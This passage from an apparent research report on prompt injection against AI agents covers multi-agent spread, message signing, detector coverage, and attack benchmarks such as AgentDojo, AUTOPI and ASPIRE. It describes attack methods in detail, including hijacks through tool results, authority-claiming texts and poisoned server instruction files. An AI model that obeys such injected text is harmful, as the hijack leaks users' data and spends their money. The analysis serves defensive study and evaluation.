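Along a single chain, an attack that needs three handoffs, each with a 0.3 chance of success, works only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if every agent contacts four others, there are 4³ = 64 chains of three handoffs, and about 1.7 of them (64 × 0.027) are expected to succeed. An attack can therefore spread steadily across a network even if it rarely succeeds along any one path.

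Zhang and colleagues apply the same calculation to OpenClaw. Assuming five contacts per round, they get an R of 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 (5 × 0.84) and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. The best set of written security rules they tested lowered the attack's average success rate across four models from 65% to 37%. With five contacts, that would reduce R from about 3.3 to 1.9, so the attack would still spread, but more slowly.

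They also estimate what happens if operators clean a share γ of the infected agents in each round and the cleaned agents can catch the attack again. In their model, the infected share of the network settles at

1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + kp).

Cleaning half of the infected agents in every round would leave about 37% of Kimi-K2.5 agents infected at any time (1 − 0.693/1.099). For Minimax-M2.5, the figure is 58%.

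These projections are probably too high for a real network. The five contacts are an assumption, and the success rates come from test chats where nobody interrupted the three rounds of persuasion. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, because other messages would compete for an agent's attention and people might notice the requests. The model also assumes that the same attack can reinfect a cleaned agent as easily as before, but an operator who found the infection would probably fix the setting that allowed it.

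### Spread outside the laboratory

Most evidence of spread comes from researchers attacking systems they had set up themselves. Microsoft's red team tested under conditions closer to real use, because it attacked deployed products. In several tests, an outside input led to stolen data or movement into other parts of the system, and nobody had to do anything except start the agent. But these were authorised tests, and Microsoft doesn't say how many involved one agent hijacking another.

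There is evidence that people have planted prompt injections for agents to read on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a report that identified 506 prompt injection attacks there. We can't tell from this count how many agents obeyed the injections or how many passed them on, and calculating R would require both figures.

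An attacker could also reach Moltbook's agents through its server, without spreading anything from one agent to another. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that when an OpenClaw agent joins the network, it adds a recurring task to fetch an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. An attacker who gained control of that file could reach every active agent within about half an hour. Making the agents suspicious of one another would not help, because the instruction would come from the server.

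### Signed messages and their limit

Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures includes "inter-agent trust escalation", in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or false permissions and the orchestrator doesn't check. For example, a hijacked mail agent might label its report as coming from the finance agent, which has authority to approve payments. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy problem, except that the attacker causes the confusion with ordinary language.

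Microsoft recommends that agents in high-risk systems prove their identity cryptographically. During setup, the operator gives each agent a private key. The software around the agent uses this key to sign each message, and the receiver's software checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes the message or signs it with a different key. If the check passes, the orchestrator can look up what the sender is allowed to do instead of relying on claims in the message.

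Signing messages between agents stops an email from passing as a message from the finance agent, and stops an intruder from altering messages in transit. The signature check runs outside the language model, so persuasive wording can't affect it. In a test reported in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), signing cut the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%.

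But a signature only proves which agent sent a message. If the mail agent reads a stranger's instruction and repeats it in its report, its software signs the report as usual and the check succeeds. The fake error message would also pass, because the file agent did send it, as would the leaked social security numbers, because the database agent did report them. A signed self-copying message would pass at every hop if each hijacked agent had a valid key.

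Paul and Nandy define "response poisoning" as a compromised agent putting instructions into its own output. They list it among the attacks that signing prevents, because injected text can't forge a signature, but a compromised agent doesn't need to forge one. Their system also attached a record of every agent that had contributed to a message, which may explain part of the improvement.

A record of where text came from could help when the sending agent has been hijacked, if the record also covered outside content. Trail of Bits suggests labelling each input with its source and adding to the label as the text moves through the system. Software outside the model would then block steps the operator had ruled out, such as running code because of something on a web page.

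The label would have to apply to an agent's whole message, because the software can't identify which sentences in a report came from a stranger. GPT-4.1 mini's paraphrase showed that an instruction's wording can change at a handoff. In the office example, the mail agent's entire report would count as outside content, including the real dates of the supplier's meeting. A rule against spending money on the basis of outside content would block the prepaid room for the second traveller, but also the employee's own train and hotel until someone approved them.

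## Why an uncovered route can matter more than accuracy on a covered one

Signing the messages between agents does not stop an agent from following an instruction in a calendar invitation. Most defences have similar gaps, because each works on only some of the routes by which an adversary can reach an agent. Route coverage is the share of routes on which a defence works at all. Bhavsar and colleagues, who listed seven variants of goal hijack for the monitoring company Galileo, write that "coverage gaps matter more than raw detection accuracy".

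Their article offers no calculation or data for this claim, but four premises would support it:

1. The attacker chooses the route.
2. Several routes lead to the same harm.
3. A detector built for one route may not work on another.
4. One successful attack can be enough.

If all four premises hold, attackers will avoid the route with the good detector, so the detector's accuracy will hardly matter. Each premise is true of only some agents.

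### When the premises hold

Attackers can use only the routes they can write to. A stranger can email the office assistant but can't type into its input box, while a shop's customer can type to the support agent but probably can't edit the documents it retrieves. If a chatbot has no tools or documents, attackers have only one route, and it makes sense for the operator to spend the whole budget on one filter.

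The attacker also has to find the gap, since companies don't usually announce which inputs they scan, but that may not take long. If one of six routes is open and an attacker tries them in random order, finding it takes 3.5 attempts on average, although the earlier attempts may set off an alarm.

Different routes often lead to the same harm, because the harm depends mostly on the agent's tools. An instruction to forward invoices can reach the office assistant by email, invitation, shared file or pasted text, and each time the attack ends with the same call to the mail tool. But some inputs are too narrow to carry an instruction. The personal agent Mayva receives only the number of unread messages from the inbox, so that input needs no detector. A list of unscanned inputs would include it and so overstate the danger.

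The evidence is mixed on whether detectors work across routes. An and colleagues found that a detector trained to spot injected text was useless against messages from hijacked agents. A model's own resistance can also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a constrained coding environment, but that most attacks eventually succeeded when it ran as a screen-operating agent.

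But emails, calendar entries and files usually reach an agent as tool results, so one scanner can check them all. The DeBERTa classifier that Jiang and colleagues tested was built for single messages, yet it caught most of the text planted in their slower attacks. A detector's original purpose doesn't determine where it will work, so an operator has to test it on each route.

For some harms, one successful attack is enough. A company can't recall leaked social security numbers, for example. In a hypothetical case from Bhavsar and colleagues, opposing counsel hides an instruction in a contract that a law firm's agents are reviewing. The intake agent obeys it and mislabels a clause. The compliance and risk-scoring agents rely on that label, so the one instruction gets past all three reviews and the firm signs a bad contract.

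By contrast, a customer who talks a support agent into waiving one fee costs the operator very little. A hotel that steers AI travel agents towards its own rooms has to succeed many times to earn much. For harms like these, the average success rate matters more than whether any attack succeeds at all.

### The weakest route

Damianakis and Psounis give the idea a mathematical form in the paper on AUTOPI, their automated attacker. Let f be the target and C the set of all classes of injection technique. An evaluation tests only some of those classes, S. For each class c, R_c(f) is the target's survival, meaning how well it holds out against an attacker who does their best but may use only that class. Then

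min_{c∈S} R_c(f) ≥ min_{c∈C} R_c(f).

The left side is the worst result among the classes evaluated, and the right side is the worst result among all classes. Leaving classes out can't lower the minimum, so an incomplete evaluation either gets the worst case right or makes the target look safer than it is. It gets the worst case right only if S includes the weakest class or one tied with it.

Damianakis and Psounis present the inequality as an illustration, in which each c is a way of constructing an injection. The same algebra applies if each c is a route. Suppose a company tests its agent only on direct injection, and the agent resists 99% of attacks. The left side is then 0.99, but the right side could be zero if nothing stops an instruction in a calendar invitation.

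They also cite a Google DeepMind result that shows how much techniques can differ in effectiveness. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker was limited to forging turns of the conversation, the model resisted in only 36%. An ideal attacker with a free choice of techniques would do at least as well as a restricted one, since it could choose the same technique. The automated attacker evidently didn't search well enough to find this weakness, so even an unrestricted test can miss the worst case.

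Even the minimum can overstate the agent's security when an attacker combines routes. Suppose emails break an agent in half of all scenarios and calendar invitations break it in the other half. The agent survives 50% of scenarios on each route, so the minimum is 50%, but an attacker who tries both routes breaks it in every scenario.

### Two detectors compared

Suppose a company can buy one of two detectors for its office assistant. Detector A catches 99% of direct attacks and nothing on any other route. Detector B catches 80% of attacks on every route. If q is the share of attacks that are not direct, A misses

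0.01(1 − q) + q = 0.01 + 0.99q

of all attacks, and B misses 0.20 for any value of q.

| Attacks that are not direct | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 20% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 20% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

The detectors perform equally well when q is 0.19/0.99, or about 19%. If 90% of attacks are direct and attackers never change their methods, A is clearly the better choice despite its poor coverage.

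Attackers who can switch routes choose q themselves. Once they learn that emails get through, they can stop sending direct attacks, and A then misses everything. Its 99% accuracy protects the company only from attackers who can't switch or don't know that emails get through.

B fails in a different way, because covering every route with a mediocre detector doesn't stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting past B, ten attempts give an attacker an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one success. To hold that figure to 20%, B would have to catch about 97.8% of individual attacks.

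B would raise an alarm on about eight of the ten attempts, and Damianakis and Psounis note that each failed attempt could get the attacker caught. If the company blocks a sender at the first alarm, an attacker with one address succeeds only if the first message gets through, which happens 20% of the time. New email addresses are easy to get, so blocking works better against customers who need an account. But an attacker using a route that A ignores never triggers an alarm, and the company may not learn that anyone is trying.

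A missed attack succeeds only if the model follows the injected instructions. If the model follows 1% of the injections that reach it, ten independent attempts have a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once on a route that A does not cover, compared with 2.0% under B. A more resistant model lowers both figures, but the attacker's chance under B is still about a fifth of the chance under A.

The case for coverage is stronger when the company already owns A and is deciding what to improve. Raising A's detection rate on direct attacks from 99% to 100% would stop a further 0.01(1 − q) of all attacks. Adding a detector that catches only half the attacks on the other routes would stop a further 0.5q. The second option stops more attacks whenever more than about 2% of attacks are not direct, even if no attacker switches routes. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which could change the answer.

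### Fourteen attacks on a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy tested defences on different routes in a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator assigned work to agents that retrieved company filings, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. The agents had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

The two researchers defined 14 attack vectors, or ways of getting an instruction to one of the agents, and wrote 50 attack texts for each. They counted an attack as successful if the targeted agent did something outside its permitted role.

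| Category | Vectors | One of the vectors | Success by vector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 3 | User input that imitates system formatting | 16–22% | 19% |
| Tool results | 4 | Instructions in a retrieved document | 38–48% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | A very long report that crowds out the receiver's rules | 26–36% | 31% |
| Orchestrator manipulation | 3 | An instruction that sends a task to the wrong agent | 24–32% | 28% |

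Direct injection is the most studied of the four categories, and it succeeded least often. Attacks in tool results succeeded more than twice as often, so a filter on user input would have covered the route where this system was already strongest.

Paul and Nandy then added message signing and three other defences, separately and together. Boundary checks examine each message's format and length and use a classifier to look for instructions. Tool limits stop an agent from calling tools outside its role. Anomaly detection compares the traffic between agents with a map of which agents should send messages to which others.

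The table shows attack success rates in percent. The average weights each category by its number of vectors, and the last column gives the category with the highest rate.

| Defence | Direct | Tool results | Between agents | Orchestrator | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 | 43 |
| Message signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 | 43 |
| Boundary checks | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 | 31 |
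| Tool limits | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 | 34 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 | 38 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Message signing shows the difference between the average attack success rate and the worst case. It cut successful attacks between agents by 91% and lowered the average success rate by about a third. But it had no effect on direct injection or tool results, so an attacker who could plant text in a document still succeeded 43% of the time. Only all four defences combined brought the success rate below 5% in every category.

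Paul and Nandy placed the boundary checks on every message entering or leaving an agent, yet attacks between agents still succeeded 31% of the time. The paper doesn't explain why. An operator who saw only a diagram of the system would have assumed the checks covered this route.

Several of the attacks between agents also begin with an already compromised agent. The study's attacker controls only the content that agents read, so they would have to compromise that agent first. It is unclear from the paper whether the 31% includes the chance of that first step. If it doesn't, an outsider who started with a poisoned tool result would succeed about 13% of the time (0.43 × 0.31), and attacks between agents would be less attractive than the table suggests.

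The exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all date from 2024. Paul and Nandy also reported only the highest of the three models' rates for each vector, which pushes the figures up. If all three models had a true rate of 30% and faced 50 attempts each, the highest observed rate would average about 35%.

The fixed set of 50 texts per vector probably makes the defences look better than they are. While preparing the texts, Paul and Nandy reworked any that failed until those texts could get past the agents' instructions, but they didn't rework them against the four new defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers beat state-of-the-art defences more than 85% of the time.

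Some of the arithmetic is also doubtful. The paper gives an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but the category rates average 3.2%. Four vectors with 50 texts each would produce 200 attempts, and 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, which isn't a whole number of successes. Either the defended tests used a different number of attempts or the table contains an error. Neither problem would change the main pattern: each defence helped a lot in some categories and little or not at all in others.

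### When training on one route weakens another

Defending one route can also make an uncovered route more vulnerable. Damianakis and Psounis cite a finding from Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early snapshots (versions saved during development) more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes.

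The weakness in early snapshots persisted in the released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, states that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection evaluation in the report, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in pasted text. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), which examined the report's section on the problem, writes that Anthropic describes it as a regression from both Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

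The training could have caused the problem because pasted text arrives inside the user's own message, with no tool label. A model that learns to distrust instructions labelled as tool results may also learn to rely more on labels, and so treat anything under the user's label as what the user wants. That habit helps protect against instructions in a web page the agent fetches, but not against those in an email the user pastes. Ye and colleagues found that four open models paid too little attention to labels, and a developer correcting for that could easily go too far. This is only a possible mechanism, and Anthropic may have found a different one.

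The regression fits the inequality well. Anthropic's reported evaluations make up S, and Opus 5.5 looks at least as safe as Opus 5 on all of them. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". That is true of the routes in the evaluations, but a company whose staff mostly paste emails into a chat window could be worse off after upgrading.

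Digital Matters looked for a percentage and found none, so we don't know how much worse. A large improvement on web pages and tools might easily outweigh a small regression on pasted text. The claim about the cause also relies on Damianakis and Psounis's account of Anthropic's finding.

He and colleagues (2026) report a second case in which narrow training did harm outside the range it covered. They trained a model to resist injections using automatically generated attacks that clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The increase is modest, and it concerns attack techniques instead of routes.

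Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers who build on the model, lists the problem with pasted text among the behaviours they may observe and advises them to mark pasted text in user messages. This helps only if the software can identify which text the user pasted. When an employee copies an email into a plain chat box, the software has no reliable way to detect where the email begins and ends.

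### Differences in exposure and harm

Treating every route as equally important would be a mistake. An operator who knew enough about the attacks could estimate the expected loss as

Σ_r n_r (1 − d_r) h_r,

where n_r is the number of attacks on route r, d_r is the share that the detector catches, and h_r is the average cost of an attack it misses. A gap on a route that nobody uses, or that can't lead to much harm, adds little to the total.

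Suppose the company faces 1,000 direct attacks a month and 20 by other routes, and that a missed attack costs $20 on any route. Detector A misses 10 direct attacks and all 20 of the others, for a loss of $600. Detector B misses 200 direct attacks and 4 of the others, for a loss of $4,080. B is the better purchase only if a missed attack by another route costs more than about $240, or 12 times as much as a missed direct one.

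A difference of that size is plausible when direct attacks are attempts to get small refunds and the other attacks steal a mailbox. It is much less plausible for a shop's support agent that reads only the shop's own return policy. The operator has to estimate this difference separately for each agent, and an average over many companies won't help much.

Estimating n_r is harder. A company's logs show the attacks that its detectors caught or that caused visible damage, so an unscanned route will show few attacks whether or not attackers are using it. Past counts are also a poor guide if attackers respond to the defence. If an operator buys A because 98% of last year's attacks were direct, that share may fall once direct attacks stop working.

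The worst-case inequality is therefore the safer guide for rare but severe harms, while the expected-loss formula is more useful for frequent small losses. An office assistant faces both, so its operator might accept that attackers will sometimes obtain trivial favours but insist on protection wherever an outsider's text could lead to a payment or a leak.

### More scanning brings more false alarms

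Every additional scanner can also stop legitimate work. The classifier in Paul and Nandy's boundary checks has a false positive rate of 2.3%, so if it checks only the user's request, it wrongly flags about one harmless job in 43. Their typical job also involves 15 messages between agents. If the classifier checks each message once and its errors are independent, about 30% of harmless jobs will have at least one message wrongly flagged (1 − 0.977¹⁵).

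To keep the total at 2.3% of jobs, the rate for each message would have to fall to about 0.16%. The operator could lower it by making the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier would then miss more attacks. Limited tolerance for interruptions therefore creates a tradeoff between coverage and accuracy, which the comparison of detectors A and B left out.

The 30% figure is probably too high because it assumes that false alarms are independent. A classifier that wrongly flags one message about "overriding" an accounting entry will tend to flag the others in the same job, so the false alarms will cluster in fewer jobs. But those jobs may matter to the company, and an alarm in the middle of a job is more disruptive than one at the start, when the user can rephrase the request.

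Processing time is a smaller problem. Paul and Nandy report that signing and boundary checks together added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds, an increase of 4.7%. That delay would be more acceptable for most office work than a 30% chance of interruption, which would be too high.

This objection limits how an operator should extend coverage, but it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous route uncovered. The operator can start with the routes that outsiders can write to and that lead to harmful actions. Where a detector isn't accurate enough to block text automatically, it can still record a warning, so that the route no longer appears free of attacks only because it isn't monitored.

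### How much existing guardrails cover

Bhavsar and colleagues write that most guardrails catch direct injection and perhaps injection in retrieved documents, but miss the other five of the seven variants they list. Galileo sells detection software that it presents as covering the whole list, so it benefits if readers believe this claim. The article doesn't name the guardrails or describe a test of them. To support the claim, someone would have to survey which guardrails companies have installed, then attack those products through each route.

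Research on individual defences can't replace such a survey, but it suggests the claim is too simple. Paul and Nandy's boundary checks lowered attack success in three of their four categories. But they were a research defence placed throughout the system, and a company that installs the same classifier only on its chat window would get much less from it.

A detector placed on a route may still miss attacks there. For retrieved documents, Bhavsar and colleagues publish a rule that blocks any text containing one of six phrases typical of crude injections. In one of their own hypothetical attacks, the metadata of an insurance claim contains a hidden instruction to compile a month of claims and email them to an outside address. The rule would let this through because it contains none of the six phrases. The rule would also block a harmless equipment manual that mentioned an override switch.

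They pair this rule with a small language model meant to catch differently worded attacks, but they don't give the model's detection rate. They do set a high standard for accuracy, writing that a guardrail needs an F1 score of at least 95% on a company's own data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. If one item in 1,000 is hostile and both shares are 95%, the guardrail can raise only one false alarm for about every 20,000 harmless items.

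Even a good detector protects only the places where someone has installed it. Galileo's open-source tool, Agent Control, checks the functions that a developer has marked in the agent's code, and Bhavsar and colleagues warn that any unmarked path is unprotected. If a developer later adds a calendar connection and forgets to mark it, the agent has a new unprotected route, but the detector's accuracy score stays the same.

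## How coverage is measured

A detector's accuracy score applies only to the attacks in the test. To judge what the test left out, an operator also needs to know its route coverage and technique coverage. Route coverage is the share of routes the test used, and technique coverage is the share of known ways of constructing an injection that it tried.

A company that emails its office assistant 30 kinds of injection has tested many techniques on one route. It would test three routes, though with a single technique, if it planted the same blunt order in an email, in pasted text and in another agent's report.

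Most experiments measure technique coverage, probably because rewording a planted message is easier than building a new path into an agent. A fake error message that hijacks an agent from a web page will probably work from an email too, because both usually reach the model as tool results. A failed attack is weaker evidence about other routes, as Claude Opus 5.5's weakness on pasted text showed.

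### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Damianakis and Psounis call AgentDojo the de facto standard of the research literature. It simulates a bank, a travel service, an office and a workspace in the chat service Slack. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, and a test runs as follows:

1. The software places the attacker's text in data that the agent will read while doing the user's task.
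2. The agent receives the user's request and works on it with its tools.
3. A program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's task happened.

In one Slack scenario, the user asks the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to Alice. The attacker has placed text on the article's web page to make the agent send Alice a phishing link.

AgentDojo also measures whether the agent finishes the user's task. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks without an attack and 50% under attack, so an attack can keep an agent from finishing the user's task even when it doesn't hijack the agent.

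Li and colleagues count 629 attack scenarios in AgentDojo, but version 1.2.2, which Damianakis and Psounis used, has 949. Of those, 560 are office scenarios, so an overall success rate mostly reflects how an agent does on office tasks.

All the scenarios use one route, external-channel injection through tool results, although the injected text can appear in several places. Every scenario has an honest user and a single agent. A perfect score is therefore no evidence of how an agent would handle a dishonest customer, a recurring invitation or another agent that has been hijacked.

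The wording of the attacks is fixed too, so developers can train models to resist it. AgentDojo's standard message now succeeds in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, a recent open-weight model, and in 4.1% of 97 sampled scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A low attack success rate could mean that a model resists injection in general, or only that it has learned to resist an old message.

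### Which routes benchmarks test

Li and colleagues reviewed 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the benchmarks by type of risk, so matching their categories to routes takes some judgement.

| Route | Closest category in the review | Benchmarks with that main focus |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Harmful requests from the user | 4 |
| External-channel injection | Indirect prompt injection | 5 |
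| Multi-turn manipulation | None | – |
| Scheduled prompts | None (memory and state, with 7, is the nearest) | – |
| Spread between agents | Multi-agent risks | 9 |

Only the match for external channels is close. The benchmarks for harmful requests mostly test whether an agent will help with things like fraud or cybercrime. A customer seeking an undeserved refund isn't asking for that kind of help, so an agent could do well on all four and still grant the refund.

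Some of the nine multi-agent benchmarks also cover the same risks. Three test collusion between agents, and two test leaks of private information. Li and colleagues found none that tests cascading failures between agents in production systems. Studies such as AgentWorm have measured spread between agents, but operators don't yet have several established tests for it to choose from.

The review includes AgentLAB's gradual attacks but lists them under memory. None of the 40 descriptions mentions a trigger that fires on a schedule. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) cites a closer match from outside the review, a study that found background activity could silently pollute an OpenClaw agent's memory.

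The type of test limits the evidence further. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in a sandbox and only one uses live systems. Twenty-four of the 40 measure safety without checking whether the agent still does useful work, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on those benchmarks.

### When the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how much testing with fixed attacks can overstate a defence's strength. They chose 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

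The team then picked the attack most likely to work against each defence. Its automated attackers proposed a batch of texts, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. One used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for texts that worked. Another wrote new texts based on successful ones, and a third used the target model's internal calculations. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

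Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The team tested two of the defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, on AgentDojo with fixed and adaptive attacks. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In the contest, people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

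The AgentDojo attacks used the same route before and after the increase, so the increase came from better texts and more attempts. One successful text presented the attacker's steps as a requirement for finishing the user's task. Repeating the user's request didn't stop this attack, because the agent was still trying to fulfil that request.

These attackers had far more computing power than most criminals would use on one mailbox, and some had access to a model's internals. The rates therefore measure whether a determined attacker can beat a defence, and are a poor guide to how often it will fail in use. They still undermine the original near-zero figures. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *PIArena* that many defences first reported as effective worked poorly on other datasets and attacks.

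### AUTOPI's search through the techniques

An attacker who adapts may still rely on a few tricks. Damianakis and Psounis built AUTOPI to try many. It works through PIATLAS, their taxonomy of injection techniques, using a copy with 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, the full version of the search has three steps:

1. It tries AgentDojo's standard message.
2. A language model writes one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, fitted to the scenario.
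3. When an injection fails, the same model reads the record of the run, diagnoses the failure and writes up to three variants that keep the same sub-technique.

The search stops at the first success or after 529 attempts. In a simpler version, AUTOPI only rewrites the standard message, up to 600 times.

Damianakis and Psounis compared both versions with three other automated attackers, and the table shows the results against Qwen3.6-35B. PIMiner uses a library of strategies it built by attacking this same model on AgentDojo. CtH (Climbing the Hill) is a model trained with reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant targets. AutoDojo uses a language model to improve injections without prior training.

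| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Sub-techniques that worked (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard message only | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| AUTOPI, full search | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AUTOPI, rewriting only | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% | 21 | 38 |

The shares of scenarios broken come from runs that used roughly equal computing power, while the technique counts come from longer runs. AutoDojo's 62.2% leaves out the office, the hardest of the four settings. On the same three settings, AUTOPI's full search broke 73.6% of scenarios and CtH broke 96.9%.

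CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AUTOPI's full search but used far fewer techniques. More than 99% of CtH's successful texts claimed some authority, and 95% argued that the agent had an obligation to comply. A developer who trained a model to resist CtH's attacks might stop most of them but still leave the model open to an instruction in French, which worked for AUTOPI in one travel scenario.

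AUTOPI has an advantage on this measure because Damianakis and Psounis used the same taxonomy to guide the search and to count its results. To reduce the bias, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful text without knowing which attacker wrote it. They also compared equal samples of 98 successes, which narrowed AUTOPI's lead over PIMiner to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner did as well or better across all scenarios, while AUTOPI led on the scenarios that the standard message couldn't break. AUTOPI's attacks seem more varied than PIMiner's, but by less than the full counts of 31 and 22 techniques suggest.

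Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AUTOPI's full search succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios. CtH and PIMiner each succeeded in 5, and the standard message alone succeeded in 4. The paper's abstract describes this difference of one or two scenarios as a success rate 20% to 50% higher than those of the other adaptive attackers.

Only 9 techniques worked for AUTOPI against Haiku 5.5. This is a good sign for the model because AUTOPI tried nearly every sub-technique in the scenarios it failed to break. The same result would be worrying if an attacker had tried only 9 techniques, since every one would have worked. Reports on technique coverage should therefore include both the number of techniques tried and the number that worked.

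The conditions also favoured the attacker. AUTOPI had access to the user's task and the agent's visible actions after each attempt, and it could fail hundreds of times without being blocked. Damianakis and Psounis call this threat model "deliberately permissive" and say their rates don't estimate the risk in real use. They also didn't search over routes, since AgentDojo determined where the text went. The 31 working techniques are a reason to test other routes, but they don't measure how the model would perform on them.

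No adaptive attacker succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in more than 6.2% of the 97 scenarios, so a current model's training can hold up much better than the add-on defences that Nasr and colleagues beat in the twelve-defence study. The comparison is limited because the two studies used different attackers and budgets, and no human contestants attacked Haiku 5.5 in this test.

Damianakis and Psounis also replayed successful AUTOPI texts against three newer defences that constrain the system around the model. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the texts worked again, and the defences reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. The true success rates could be much higher because the replayed texts were not adapted to the defences, the same weakness Nasr and colleagues criticised.

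### More successes, fewer weaknesses

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated attacker from researchers at Google and Michigan State University, comes closer to measuring routes. It defines a vulnerability as a combination of a consequence, an injection method and a place where the injected text sits, such as a mailbox or calendar. An unwanted email triggered by a calendar entry therefore counts separately from one triggered by a message in the inbox.

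ASPIRE has an exploring part, which proposes tests of consequences and places it knows little about, and an exploiting part, which repeats and extends attacks that look promising. He et al. ran each part alone and then both together, against an agent using Gemini 3.7 Flash in AgentDojo's environments.

| Search | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
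| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploiting search had a higher success rate than the other search but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The gap is partly due to the design, which limited the exploiting search to ideas from an initial survey of the agent. Even so, a company that judged its testers by success rate would have preferred the exploiting search, despite its lower coverage.

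The count may include the same flaw more than once. If an agent trusts any instruction that looks like a to-do item, for example, ASPIRE may record that flaw once in the mailbox and again in the calendar. The 96 vulnerabilities could therefore come from far fewer underlying faults. Both entries are still useful to an operator who scans each channel separately.

ASPIRE also shows how the two measures can rank defences differently. The success rates below are from He and colleagues, and the share of vulnerabilities each defence removed is from Damianakis and Psounis.

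| Defence | Tests that succeeded | Vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | – |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 7.3% |
| MELON | 51.0% | 18.8% |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 12.5% |

MELON, which looks for actions that don't depend on the user's task, hardly changed the success rate but removed the most vulnerabilities, 18 of the 96. The success rate may have stayed high because ASPIRE adapts. When a defence closes some paths, the search can use its remaining tests on those still open.

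The search reached every place in the test environments where an attacker could put text. One of its attacks used only the title of a Slack channel with no messages to get the agent to invite outsiders to the workspace. But attacks through these places are all external-channel injection.

He and colleagues also report that three earlier kinds of attacker succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the same model. The comparison favors ASPIRE, because it wrote both the user's harmless request and the planted text, while the others were given fixed user tasks. A real attacker usually can't choose what the victim asks.

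### When training attacks repeat themselves

Developers also train models on successful attacks, so a test that misses some techniques can leave the next model vulnerable to them. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology studied this problem in November 2026.

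Researchers compared two tools that train a language model to write injections. The first comes from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), and the second, RL-Hammer, from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025). Both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

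| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Highest hijack rate after retraining | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence, which the researchers attribute at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse that trick on other tasks. Each tool has a check meant to enforce variety, but the check measures differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore teach a model to resist only a few techniques.

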